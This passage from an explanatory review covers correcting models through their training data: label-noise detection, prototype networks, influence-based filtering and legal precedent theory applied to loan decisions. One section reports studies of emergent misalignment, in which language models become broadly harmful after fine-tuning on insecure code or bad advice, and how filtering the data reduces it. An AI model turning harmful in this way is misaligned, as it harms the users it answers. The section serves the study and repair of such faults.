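The researchers tested CINCER on five data sets, including census records, newsgroup posts and handwritten digits, after corrupting 20 percent of the training labels at random. They report no human participants, and used the original labels as a simulated person's answers.

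CINCER found about 75 percent of the wrong labels, compared with about 50 percent for the other methods, with a similar number of questions. Showing the nearest neighbor instead of the influential case produced less accurate models, even on the census data, where it led to as many corrections.

A real person would make mistakes that the simulated one did not. Influential cases can look nothing like the new record, as Teso and colleagues acknowledge, so the person may not see why the two are shown together. Random errors are also easier to catch than systematic ones. If one branch had mislabeled hundreds of customers in the same way, its new records would match its old ones, and the model might not flag them. Teso and colleagues suggest checking groups of cases to catch such errors.

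### Adding examples that a person has rated

Other faults come from gaps in the training data. In *HILDIF*, Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to predict that it does whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. For example, they may predict that "The applicant called the officer" follows from "The officer called the applicant".

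For each of five cases, the method finds the 10 or 20 training examples that most help the model with that case. A person rates from 1 to 5 how similar each example is to the case, where "similar" means both involve the same shortcut. A program then writes ten paraphrases of the example for every point in its rating, and the model trains on those, so the person's ratings determine how much of each kind of data is added.

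One real person, an expert user, gave the ratings. The table shows accuracy on sentence pairs where the right answer was "does not follow", with 20 training examples per case. Guessing would score 50 percent. The three columns show results for versions of the shortcut in which the second sentence reuses the first one's words in any order, copies an unbroken stretch of it, or copies a complete grammatical unit from it.

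| Repair | Same words | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| Handpicked cases, every example rated 5 automatically | 3.8 | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| Handpicked cases, rated by the expert | 20.8 | 18.8 | 41.6 |
| Random cases, rated by the expert | 2.1 | 4.2 | 19.2 |

The expert's ratings helped a lot when the researchers had handpicked cases that showed the shortcut. They made little difference with random cases, probably because many of the pairs involved several shortcuts or none, which made them hard to compare. The repair could therefore work well only if someone already knew about the fault. Even then, the model remained far below chance on the first two kinds of pair.

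The repair also lowered accuracy on pairs where the second sentence did follow, from 99.6 to 92.7 percent for the first kind and from 99.0 to 90.8 percent for the third. The model had become more likely to answer that the second sentence did not follow, sometimes wrongly. The repair helped overall because the gains were larger than these losses, but a test that covered only the original fault would have missed the losses.

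With only one rater, the experiment can't show whether other people would do as well. The automatic ratings also produced the maximum number of paraphrases for every example, so the expert's version probably differed in both the amount and the content of the added data.

### Forbidding a prototype

In a prototype network such as ProtoPNet, a person can correct the examples that the model uses in its calculation, without touching the training data. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, show her each prototype along with the training images that match it best. If the prototype represents a patch of sky instead of part of a bird, she forbids it. She can also mark a good prototype as one to keep. The network then trains further with two extra terms:

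usual loss + λ₁ × (strongest match to a forbidden patch) − λ₂ × (weakest match to an approved patch)

The program computes both matches for each class and averages them. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the terms. The first term also discourages the network from relearning the same shortcut.

In one test, the researchers pasted colored squares onto the training images of three bird species. After one correction per square, the network did as well on clean test images as a network trained without the squares. A rival method, in which people mark the relevant pixels of individual images, did not reach that level even when people marked every training image.

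The network's reliance on natural backgrounds was harder to correct. After it stopped using tree branches to recognize one species, it began using a chain that appeared in the same species' photographs, and needed another round of corrections. The average F1 score across five species rose from 0.56 to 0.62. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On chest X-rays from other collections, several rounds of corrections raised a COVID-19 detection model's F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54, which is a large improvement but still low.

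The first version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* reports no recruited participants. A later version adds an online experiment in which laypeople gave the feedback, and reports that the feedback was simple to give and effective. But recognizing that a patch of sky isn't a bird takes no special knowledge, and laypeople might do worse with X-rays.

In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, Guo and colleagues (2025) avoid repeated retraining by producing many accurate prototype networks, so a user can correct a problem in real time. They demonstrate this on a bird classifier with a planted bias and on a skin cancer model. The method guarantees performance on the training set, but a spurious signal also raises performance there, so a user would still need to test the corrected model on other data.

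### Filtering a language model's data

Two studies from 2026 apply the loop to language models, but no person does the judging. Both examine emergent misalignment, in which a model can become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code.

In *Concept Influence* (February 2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four data sets: opinions, medical advice, computer code and solutions to math problems. Half the examples in each were bad. Ordinary influence functions can favor examples that merely share an output's wording, so the researchers instead measured each example's effect on a direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil".

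One study ranked the training examples, removed some and retrained the model. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait being studied in every setting. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make a model more "evil" than training on everything. A model trained on the full insecure-code data set scored about 1 out of 100 for "evil", and one trained on only the selected examples scored about ten times as high.

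A cheaper method checks only how closely an example's representation points in the direction of the trait. It ran about 20 times faster and often worked comparably well, although it sometimes failed completely on the math data. It also gave the best result on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people, which Kowal and colleagues used to fine-tune Qwen2-7B:

| Training data | "Evil" score (0 to 100) | Score for following instructions |
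|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.5 | 38 |
| All conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
| The 5 percent ranked safest | 0.8 | 67 |

The filtered model kept the full gain in ability and avoided most of the increase in harmfulness. Some of the difference in harmfulness may come from training on less data, because harmfulness rose as the model trained on more conversations. All three "evil" scores are also low, so there was little harm to remove.

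In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues asked whether some bad examples do more damage than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, and repeated the experiment with advice about cars and education. Another language model graded the fine-tuned model's answers to 44 questions, on subjects from burning oil to the model's political beliefs. After training on the career advice, about 45 percent of the answers were misaligned.

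The researchers next removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each condition. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a program that detects harmful text.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45 |
| Most influential | about 40 |
| Least influential | almost 55 |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
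| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47 |

The influence scores are clearly informative, since the two filtered data sets are the same size but the results differ by about 15 points. However, removing the most influential fifth of the data does little to fix the model. Four in ten answers are still misaligned, and even training on a random 5 percent of the data produces about as much misalignment as training on all of it. Making the model safe would require discarding far more of this data, which could be done without ranking it.

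### Repair without an explanation

Paulo and colleagues also investigated what made the influential examples harmful. A language model rated each example on five properties a person could understand: how wrong the advice was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user was, how subtle the error was, and how confident the advice sounded. Wrongness and confidence were moderately correlated with influence. But choosing training data by these ratings changed the rate of misalignment less than choosing it by influence did, and the researchers say they have no convincing hypothesis about what the ratings missed.

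The researchers calculated the influence scores from the model's answers to the test questions, which gave the scores an advantage. That advantage probably doesn't explain the difference, since scores based on only half of the questions worked about as well.

Reading the examples suggests that blatantly bad advice does more damage than mildly bad advice. One of the most influential examples tells a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency, while one of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. The pattern is partly right, but a filter based on it does worse than the scores. Kowal and colleagues likewise warn that people who read the top-ranked examples can miss patterns or find the ones they expected.

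Whether an example is harmful seems to depend partly on what the model has already learned, which nobody can see by reading the example. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, and scores from one model usually worked less well for filtering another model's data. For the career and education advice, some pairs of models ranked the examples in partly opposite orders, whereas training the same model twice gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

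Training data can therefore help a developer correct a model without helping her understand the fault. She can remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and confirm that the model gives fewer harmful answers. But if she doesn't understand the fault, she has less basis for predicting where it might return.

A reviewer can still check the proposed changes before anyone makes them. *InfFeed* (2024), for instance, uses influence functions to pick out machine-labeled examples for annotators to check and correct. A reviewer can see that a label is wrong, or that most of the proposed removals are customers from one branch, without knowing why those examples are influential.

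How much a reviewer's check adds depends on the data. In the bad-advice experiments, all of the advice is bad, so she would approve every removal, and her approval wouldn't help identify which removals matter. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, better than the influence scores did. Yet removing the examples picked by influence score left slightly fewer misaligned answers than removing those picked by WildGuard. A reviewer would presumably have put back any good advice that the influence scores had picked for removal, and no one has tested whether this would weaken the repair.

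Her check matters most when removing accurate data would produce the desired output. If James's file contributed to Robert's refusal, deleting it might get Robert accepted. But James did default, and without his file the model would have less data on borrowers like him. Retraining would show whether the deletion got Robert accepted, but only someone who checked the file would know it was accurate.

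## How a past case binds a new one in law

A developer who dislikes the effect of James's file can delete it from the training data, but a judge must sometimes follow an earlier decision even if she thinks it was wrong. Legal theorists have studied when a past case binds a new one. Researchers in AI and law have turned parts of their answer into formal models, which a program can apply to training data.

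### What binds in a decided case

A precedent is a decided case that guides or binds decisions in later, similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* reserves the term for decisions that settle a disputed question of law. Most court cases never become precedents, because the parties agree on the law and dispute only what happened. The entry focuses on common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, where much of the law comes from court decisions instead of legislation.

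In its main example, a trustee wrongfully gives away property that he holds for someone else. The recipient paid nothing for it but acted in good faith. The court rules that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying for it, must give it back. This ruling is the holding, or *ratio decidendi*, and it binds later courts, unlike other remarks in the judgment.

Judges rarely state a holding in exact words, so later courts have to work out how broad it is. In one well-known case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable, although she had no contract with it. That holding might cover only drinks, everything people consume, or any product that could injure someone if carelessly made. The facts fit all three descriptions, so a reader has to study the court's reasoning to choose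 between them.

A higher court's holdings bind the courts below it, and most appeal courts must also follow their own past holdings. Other decisions can still be persuasive. If a good court heard the arguments in full, its conclusion is probably correct, which gives another court a reason to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this theoretical authority. A binding precedent has practical authority, meaning the decision is itself part of the law, whether or not it was the best decision.

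### Following, distinguishing and overruling

When a new case falls under a binding holding, the court must either follow the precedent or distinguish it, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a relevant way. Suppose a later recipient of trust property also paid nothing, but has since used the property as security for a loan. The court may let her keep it because she relied on the gift and would now be worse off without it.

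A court that distinguishes a precedent must keep all the conditions of the old holding and add at least one more, and the narrower rule must still produce the old result in the old case. So the court can't distinguish the new case by a fact that was also present in the earlier one. In the earlier case, the recipient of the trust property acted in good faith and still lost, so a later judge who lets someone keep trust property merely because she acted in good faith is implying that the first decision was wrong.

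Overruling removes a decision's binding force, usually for past events as well as future ones. Only some courts have the power to overrule, but even a low-ranking court may distinguish a decision of the highest court.

This makes it hard to say what kind of thing a precedent is. If it is a rule, lower courts seem able to rewrite the rules of higher ones. The legal scholar Edward Levi accepted in 1949 that rules change as courts apply them. Frederick Schauer treats holdings as rules but adds a presumption against making exceptions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grant Lamond objects that judges don't usually approach distinguishing that way. He instead sees a precedent as one court's judgment about which reasons outweighed which in a particular case. In his view, later courts must treat that judgment as correct, but they can consider reasons that the first court did not have before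 it.

### Why a wrong decision can still bind

People usually reconsider their own past decisions when they come to doubt them. The view that a court shouldn't do the same needs an argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds several of the usual arguments weaker than they look.

One argument for following past cases is equality: two people in the same legal position should receive the same treatment. But if the court treated the first person unfairly, equality is a poor reason to treat the second unfairly too. The argument works better where the law allowed more than one acceptable answer. For example, when someone innocently buys stolen goods, both the buyer and the original owner have a good claim, and legal systems differ on who keeps the goods. Once a court has chosen between them, it is fairer to make the same choice in the next case.

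Another argument for following past decisions is that people plan around them. This is partly circular, because people are entitled to rely on those decisions only if courts already have a good reason to follow them. Similarly, a company that orders stationery in January has not promised to order more in June, so its supplier is not entitled to count on a second order.

Predictability is a better reason to follow precedent. Judges make mistakes and disagree with one another, so if each started afresh, the result of a case would be hard to foresee. When precedents bind, someone who knows the earlier cases can estimate what a court will do and plan accordingly. Forward simulation tests the same ability, with a model in place of the judge. The benefit depends on judges following decisions they disagree with, since a judge who followed only the decisions she thought correct would be as hard to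 predict as one without precedents. But the harm a bad decision does can outweigh the predictability gained by following it, which is why some courts have the power to overrule precedents.

### How an analogy differs

A lawyer can also cite a case whose holding does not cover the new one and argue that the two are similar enough to deserve the same result. Such an analogy can be close or remote, and a court weighs it along with other considerations. If people may lawfully consent to a tattoo, that is a strong but not conclusive argument for letting them consent to a decorative branding.

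Which cases count as similar depends on the legal question. A knife is like a gun if the question is about weapons, and like a teaspoon if it is about cutlery. Cass Sunstein and others hold that an analogy rests on a principle that explains a group of decided cases. On another view, the judge asks how far the particular reasons for the earlier decision apply to the new case. Either way, she has to know why the earlier court decided as it did, and she cannot learn that from the facts and the result alone.

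Precedent differs most clearly from analogy when a judge thinks the earlier decision was wrong. She must follow it if it covers the new case, but she need not extend it to a case that is only similar. For example, the common law long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century, lawyers increasingly saw this rule as archaic and objectionable, and nobody proposed extending it to unmarried couples who lived together.

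### Horty's two models

The philosopher John Horty devised two models of how past cases constrain new ones. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) sets out both in logical notation. Each model describes a case as an outcome and a set of factors, each of which favors one side. The decided cases, rather than assigned weights, determine which groups of factors outweigh which others.

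Let W be the set of factors that favored the winning side in the precedent, and L the set that favored the losing side. W′ and L′ are the factors for the same two sides in the new case. In the result model, the precedent forces the same outcome if

W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The new case must therefore have every factor that helped the winner, and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. This is *a fortiori* reasoning, in which a case at least as strong as one that won must also win.

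The reason model also uses the court's stated reason, R, which consists of some or all of the factors in W. By giving that reason, the court implies that R alone was enough to outweigh L. The precedent then forces the same outcome if

R ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L

If the court cites every favorable factor, R equals W and the two models agree. The fewer factors the court cites, the more new cases the precedent controls.

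Suppose a bank treats its own decisions as precedents. It once granted a loan to an applicant with a steady job and collateral, despite her late payments, and the officer wrote that the collateral was sufficient reason. Four new people apply:

| In favor | Against | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, collateral, savings | Late payments | Must grant | Must grant |
| Steady job, collateral | Late payments, bankruptcy | Free to decide | Free to decide |
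| Collateral | Late payments | Free to decide | Must grant |
| Steady job | Late payments | Free to decide | Free to decide |

The applicant with savings is stronger than the one who got the loan, so the bank has to accept him. The bankruptcy is a consideration the first officer never weighed, so her successor can distinguish the precedent and refuse the loan. She may also grant it, since neither outcome would contradict the earlier decision.

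The two models differ on the applicant with collateral but no steady job. Under the result model, the bank is free to approve or reject the application, because it has only decided that a job and collateral together outweigh late payments. Under the reason model, the bank must approve it, because the first officer gave collateral alone as her reason and so decided that collateral outweighs late payments. If she had given the job and the collateral together as her reason, the bank would be free to decide this application under both models.

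Even when an officer is free to refuse an applicant, the precedent limits the reasons she can give. If she refuses the bankrupt applicant because of his late payments alone, she implies that late payments outweigh a steady job and collateral, which contradicts the precedent. Her reason has to include the bankruptcy. The model reproduces the rule that a court can't distinguish a new case on facts that were already present in the earlier one.

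Suppose she refuses and cites only the bankruptcy. The bank now has a second precedent, in which bankruptcy outweighs a steady job and collateral. It must therefore refuse an applicant with a bankruptcy whose only strength is a steady job. But it can still decide either way about someone with a bankruptcy, a steady job, collateral and savings, because no officer has yet weighed savings against a bankruptcy.

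The reason model depends on a reliable record of the court's reasons, which can be hard to identify in real judgments. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) discusses a lawsuit over the recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade. The court accepted that the recipe could be a trade secret even though others could easily duplicate it. The owner had taken steps to keep it secret, and the product was unique. Under the result model, a later plaintiff whose product isn't unique has a weaker case, so they can't claim that the decision binds. But the court did not mention uniqueness when it dealt with duplication, so Bench-Capon concludes that under the reason model the security measures should be sufficient on that point.

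### When precedents conflict

Both models assume a consistent case base, meaning a collection of decided cases in which no decision goes against an outcome that another one forces. Courts don't always achieve this. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give a small example about stolen trade secrets:

| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
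|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took security measures | Product can be reverse-engineered; plaintiff told outsiders | Plaintiff |
| 2 | Took security measures; defendant used deception | Product can be reverse-engineered | Defendant |
| 3 | Took security measures; defendant used deception | Product can be reverse-engineered; plaintiff told outsiders | Undecided |

The plaintiff in case 2 had a stronger claim than the plaintiff in case 1 and still lost. Under the result model, case 1 now requires the court to decide case 3 for the plaintiff, and case 2 requires it to decide case 3 for the defendant.

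Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo's earlier paper, *When Precedents Clash* (2024), proves that two precedents can force opposite outcomes in a new case only if they already conflicted with each other. Someone can therefore find the contradictions in a case base before any new case exposes them.

The facts can't settle case 3, so lawyers look at which courts decided the earlier cases, and when. As a general principle, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. Suppose case 3 comes before the English High Court, and case 1 was decided before case 2. There are several possibilities:

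- If case 1 came from the Court of Appeal and case 2 from a county court, only case 1 binds the High Court, and the plaintiff wins.
- If both came from the Supreme Court, which can depart from its own decisions, case 2 overruled case 1, and the defendant wins.
- If case 1 came from the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal decided case 2 without knowing about it, case 2 was decided *per incuriam*, in ignorance of a binding precedent. It doesn't bind, and the plaintiff wins.

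Di Florio and colleagues build these exceptions into a formal model and work out when they leave a single answer. Their method needs the court and date of every case. A spreadsheet of past borrowers may have dates, but it has no ranking of courts and no record of one outcome overruling another.

### Training data as a case base

A classifier, like a body of precedents, links descriptions of cases to outcomes. Liu, Lorini and colleagues prove that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier reproduces all its decisions and obeys one condition: if it gives a case some outcome, it must give the same outcome to every case with at least the same factors for that outcome and no additional factors against it. For instance, adding savings to an application must never turn a grant into a refusal.

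A bank could use this condition to check its loan model by looking for pairs of applicants in which the model refuses one and accepts another who is no stronger on any factor. Such a pair proves that the model is inconsistent, though not which of the two outputs is wrong. The bank needs only the model's outputs and agreement on whether each factor counts for or against an applicant.

*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) uses the theory to analyze how machine learning systems draw, or should draw, on their training data. Financial records contain numbers as well as factors that are either present or absent, but the same reasoning applies if everyone agrees on whether a higher or lower number favors the applicant.

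We can treat each past default in Robert's table, shown at the start, as a decision to refuse, and assume that an older account, a cleaner payment record, a less recent inquiry and less remaining debt all make an applicant safer. James's case does not force Robert's refusal, because James still owed much more of his instalment debt. Danielle's doesn't either, because some of her accounts had been delinquent and none of Robert's have. Each comparison fails on a single item, although the demonstration rated James as far more similar to Robert than Danielle was. A past applicant who was safer than Robert on every item and still defaulted would force a refusal, even if the two files were not very similar.

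The more factors there are, the less often a precedent forces the outcome of a new case. If each factor is present in half of all cases, independently of the others, it blocks the comparison a quarter of the time. With n factors, a randomly chosen precedent therefore forces the outcome of a random new case with probability (3/4)ⁿ, which is 32 percent for four factors and 6 percent for ten. CATO, an older program for arguing about US trade secret law, uses 26 factors, so the probability would be about 1 in 1,800.

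Real factors are not independent, and a large data set offers many precedents to try. Even so, *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, reports that *a fortiori* reasoning leaves a significant number of new cases undecided. The thesis adds an ordinary similarity measure to decide more of them, but a prediction based on similarity does not guarantee that the new case is at least as strong as the old one.

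### How consistent real data is

More data creates more opportunities for conflict. Suppose a customer with every favorable factor and no unfavorable ones defaulted after an accident. As a precedent, her case would require the bank to refuse everyone, because no applicant can be stronger. It would conflict with every loan that a customer repaid, yet removing it might make the rest of the data consistent. The same records could therefore be almost perfectly consistent if the bank counts the cases it must remove, but full of contradictions if it counts the cases in conflict, so a consistency percentage means little without its definition.

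Judges at least try to avoid such conflicts by reading earlier cases before they decide. Borrowers don't consult the bank's files before they default.

Van Woerkom and colleagues wrote software to apply the theory to several data sets and found that the theory suits some types of data better than others. Van Woerkom's dissertation, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), includes a case study of COMPAS, a controversial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

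*Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2023) shows how much conflicts can matter in practice. Its method is related to Horty's models, but it starts from a default outcome, which past cases with the opposite outcome can defeat. More specific cases can also defeat more general ones. A past case is relevant only if all its features are present in the new case.

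The method needs yes-or-no features, so the researchers took cutoffs from a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. These cutoffs can create conflicts that were not in the original data. In their example, a 20-year-old with two prior offenses reoffended and a 19-year-old with one did not. Both are recorded as "21 or under, with three or fewer prior offenses", so they now look like identical cases with opposite outcomes.

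They compared three ways of handling such cases on two data sets, one of 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS records and one of 2,000 simulated applications for a welfare benefit. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions by the basic version of their method. The COMPAS figures are averages over many settings of the decision tree, and the welfare figures use settings chosen to work well.

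| Treatment of conflicting cases | COMPAS | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 49.1 | 99.3 |
| Remove them | 57.3 | 90.5 |
| Keep the majority outcome | 64.1 | 99.5 |

The method did no better than chance on COMPAS when the conflicts were left in. Removing them was unreliable on the welfare data because some versions lost nearly all their cases. Keeping the majority outcome worked best on both datasets. With well-chosen settings, the method reached 66.3 percent on COMPAS, close to the 67.6 percent of an ordinary decision tree.

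Courts don't resolve conflicts between past cases by majority vote, though majority voting is a sensible way to predict what people will do. Ten county court decisions do not override one from the Supreme Court. Once the program has replaced a group of conflicting cases with their majority outcome, an overseer who sees only the result can't tell that the cases disagreed.

### Arguing from past cases

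Even when few precedents force an outcome, an explanation can still use those that come close. *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma) adapts the way lawyers debate the similarities and differences between cases to explain a model's outputs. The method handles numbers as well as simple factors and applies to decisions with two possible outcomes, such as whether to grant a loan. *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2023) develops this approach to justify outputs from any type of model.

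The arguments follow a pattern that CATO used. One side cites a past case with the outcome it wants. The other side points out a relevant difference, or cites a case that went the other way. The first side then tries to show that the difference doesn't matter, for example because another factor makes up for it. An officer who wanted to defend Robert's refusal could cite James's case, and a colleague could answer that James had much more debt. The officer would then need to offset that with something in Robert's file, such as his shorter credit history.

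Bench-Capon works through a dialogue of this kind in which a company sues a defendant who bribed an employee to get a trade secret. In the past case that the company cites, the defendant used deception, and the information was also available elsewhere. The program offers two replies to explain away the lack of deception in the new case. One is that bribery is just as improper as deception. The other is that the availability of the information weakened the earlier plaintiff's case, which offsets the strength that the deception added. A lawyer would see at once that the first reply is better, because bribery and deception are both improper ways of getting information, whereas availability concerns a different question. The program presents both replies as valid, and the user has to decide which one succeeds.

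His remedy is to group the factors by legal issue, such as whether the information was a trade secret or whether the defendant obtained it improperly. If nobody disputes that bribery is improper, the argument about deception no longer matters. The remaining differences can be answered only with factors that bear on the same issue. For the bank, this would mean separating an applicant's ability to repay from his record of repaying, so that a large salary could not simply cancel a history of missed payments. Someone who understands lending would have to draw up the groups.

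These arguments also come from a system that runs alongside the model, so they can show that past cases support an output without showing that those cases influenced it.

Van Woerkom (2024), in *A Fortiori Case Based Reasoning From Theory to Data*, reports the view that people should find such explanations useful because they are simple, people are familiar with reasoning by analogy, and past cases are real evidence. These reasons are plausible, but the evaluations measure data and programs, not whether people find the explanations useful. Prakken and Ratsma used three data sets. Paulino-Passos and Toni used the size of an explanation as a stand-in for how easy it is to interpret, and on COMPAS their models were more than 90 percent smaller than decision trees. A short argument may be easier to read, but in Bench-Capon's example the difficulty was choosing between two short replies.

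## Whether a training example can justify a model's decision

If Robert asks why the bank's model rejected his loan application, an officer could point to James, a borrower in the training data who had a similar file and defaulted. She might mean that James's file affected the model's output, that it helps people predict such outputs, or that it is a good reason to refuse Robert. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others.

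### Cause, prediction and justification

Retraining the model without James's file would test whether the file affected the output, and a forward simulation test would show whether seeing the file helps people predict the model's output. Neither test shows whether the file is a good reason to refuse Robert.

Suppose a clerk wrongly marked a customer as a defaulter, and her record raises the model's estimate of the risk of lending to Robert, another applicant. Her record is part of the reason the model refused him, but it doesn't justify the refusal. The record of a customer at a different bank might justify it strongly, even though the model never trained on that record. A loan officer who has worked out the model's rule may predict its refusals without knowing whether the rule is a good one.

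Prakken and Ratsma accept this separation for their own method of arguing from past cases. They offer the method as a way to find out what someone would have to assume to defend an output. For example, an officer who cites James has to assume that something else in Robert's file makes up for his much smaller debt. If she rejects that assumption, she has grounds to criticize the model.

A justified decision can still turn out wrong. If Robert's file gave the bank good reason to expect a default, refusing him was reasonable even if he would have repaid.

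### The precedent argument

The idea of treating training data as precedent rests on an analogy between a machine learning system and a court. According to *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2022), the system draws on training data as a court draws on decided cases, and both must keep as closely as possible to what came before. This overstates how closely a model follows its training data. Training makes a model fit its data on average, so it can still get one of its own training cases wrong.

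An officer could nevertheless use a training case the way a lawyer uses a precedent. Her argument would run as follows:

1. The earlier decision was right.
2. The new case resembles the earlier one in the respects that matter.
3. No equally good case points the other way.
4. Like cases deserve like treatment.
5. So the new case deserves the same outcome.

James's file doesn't fit this argument well. He could default only because the bank had lent him money, so his file records a decision to lend. If the bank treated Robert as it treated James, Robert would get his loan. The evidence against Robert is James's later default, which was not a decision by the bank.

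When the label records an outcome, such as "defaulted", the first premise has to become that the bank recorded the outcome correctly, and the fourth that similar cases tend to have similar outcomes. The argument is then about evidence instead of fair treatment, and a single case is weak evidence. If 30 of the 100 customers most like Robert defaulted, the officer learns more from that figure than from James's file. Showing her only James's file hides the 70 who repaid.

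Applicants may dislike such reasoning too. Prakken and Ratsma mention a study in which people saw decisions as less just when they came with case-based explanations than with other kinds. Perhaps they object to bearing the consequences of what someone else did.

The argument works better when the labels record decisions, such as a moderator removing a comment or a loan officer rejecting an application, but each premise can still fail.

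### Hard cases

In the simplest case, a similar training example fails to justify a decision because it is mislabeled. Suppose James repaid and a clerk recorded otherwise by mistake. James is still as similar to Robert as before, but his file no longer counts against Robert. A court's mistaken decision may still bind later courts, partly because people plan around past decisions. But Robert has never seen James's file, so he can't have planned around it, and following the clerk's mistake would protect nobody.

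Two neighbors can also have conflicting outcomes. Suppose Maria is as similar to Robert as James is, but she repaid. The officer can look for a relevant difference between James and Maria and check which of them Robert matches. If James had a large remaining debt and Maria, like Robert, had a small one, Maria is the better match. If the officer finds no such difference, neither file justifies a decision.

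A decision that was right by the standard of its time can also be a poor guide now. Caputo (2026) gives an example from US free speech law in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay comparing legal theory with methods for making AI follow human values. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court let the government punish speech that created a "clear and present danger". In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it adopted a narrower test, which requires "imminent lawless action". A program that searches for cases with similar facts would still retrieve convictions under the old test.

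A bank would have the same problem if its officers used to refuse everyone with a recent inquiry and no longer do. The officers followed the rule correctly, but resembling a past applicant in having a recent inquiry no longer matters, so the second premise fails. Caputo points out that a replaced test is still informative, because the need to replace it shows something about which features matter. The officer can learn this from an old refusal only if the record includes its date and the rule in force at the time.

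A failure is hardest to notice when the model's decision is right but the example shown to support it is irrelevant. Suppose the model refuses Robert a loan, and he is about to lose his job and would default. The display cites Danielle, who barely resembles him. The refusal is right, but Danielle's file does nothing to justify it. The loan officer may trust the next citation more if she later learns that Robert couldn't have repaid. Measuring the model's accuracy would not expose the bad citation either.

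### A label has no reasons or authority

One objection to the precedent argument is that a court explains its decision, whereas a training label gives only the result. Caputo recounts an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in which a father takes off his hat when entering a church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell which parts to copy. He might wonder whether he has to use the same hand, or whether the rule applies to other buildings. Similarly, an officer who sees "defaulted" in James's file doesn't know whether to blame his debt, his recent inquiry or something the file leaves out.

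More examples would help. If customers who resembled James in everything but his debt all repaid, his debt probably mattered. But this takes a lot of examples, because four yes-or-no features have 16 combinations and twenty have more than a million. A written reason can identify the important feature immediately.

Labels also lack the authority of a court's holding. A bank could, however, turn some of its past decisions into internal precedents. Senior officers could review 300 of them, write down the reasons for each, and require other officers to follow them unless they can distinguish the new case. The rest of the training data would still lack this authority because it would not have gone through the review.

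### The cited case may have played no part

Another objection is that the model may have reached its output without relying on the case the bank cites. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, compared the cases that influenced a model with the precedents available to judges. Given the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights, their models predicted which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court would find violated. The researchers used influence functions to estimate how much each of more than 8,000 training cases affected each prediction.

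They identified judges' precedents in two ways. A narrow list contained the cases the court had cited in its judgment, and a broad list contained every earlier case in which someone had claimed a violation of the same articles. They also separated precedents with the same outcome as the new case from those with a different outcome, and treated the latter as distinguished.

The highest rank correlation between influence and precedent was 0.18, from the broad list, for earlier cases in which the court had found the same violations as in the new one. For distinguished precedents, the correlations ranged from −0.026 to 0.020. For cases the court had cited, none was above 0.013, partly because the correlation can't be high when few cases are cited. If judges cite one available case in 1,000, even a model that ranked every cited case first would score only about 0.05.

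The more accurate models did not make better use of precedent. The most accurate of the four had an F1 score of 0.68 and an overall correlation of 0.085, while the least accurate had an F1 score of 0.64 and a correlation of 0.137. When Valvoda and Cotterell counted only correct predictions, the best overall correlation rose only from 0.157 to 0.183. So a correct prediction gives little assurance that the model relied on the cases a judge would consider.

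The comparison has weaknesses. Influence functions can be inaccurate for neural networks, as described earlier, and a court's citations don't include everything that shaped its decision. Valvoda and Cotterell also note that the descriptions of the facts contain superficial clues to the outcome, because they were written to justify the judgment. The models may have learned those clues instead of legal similarities.

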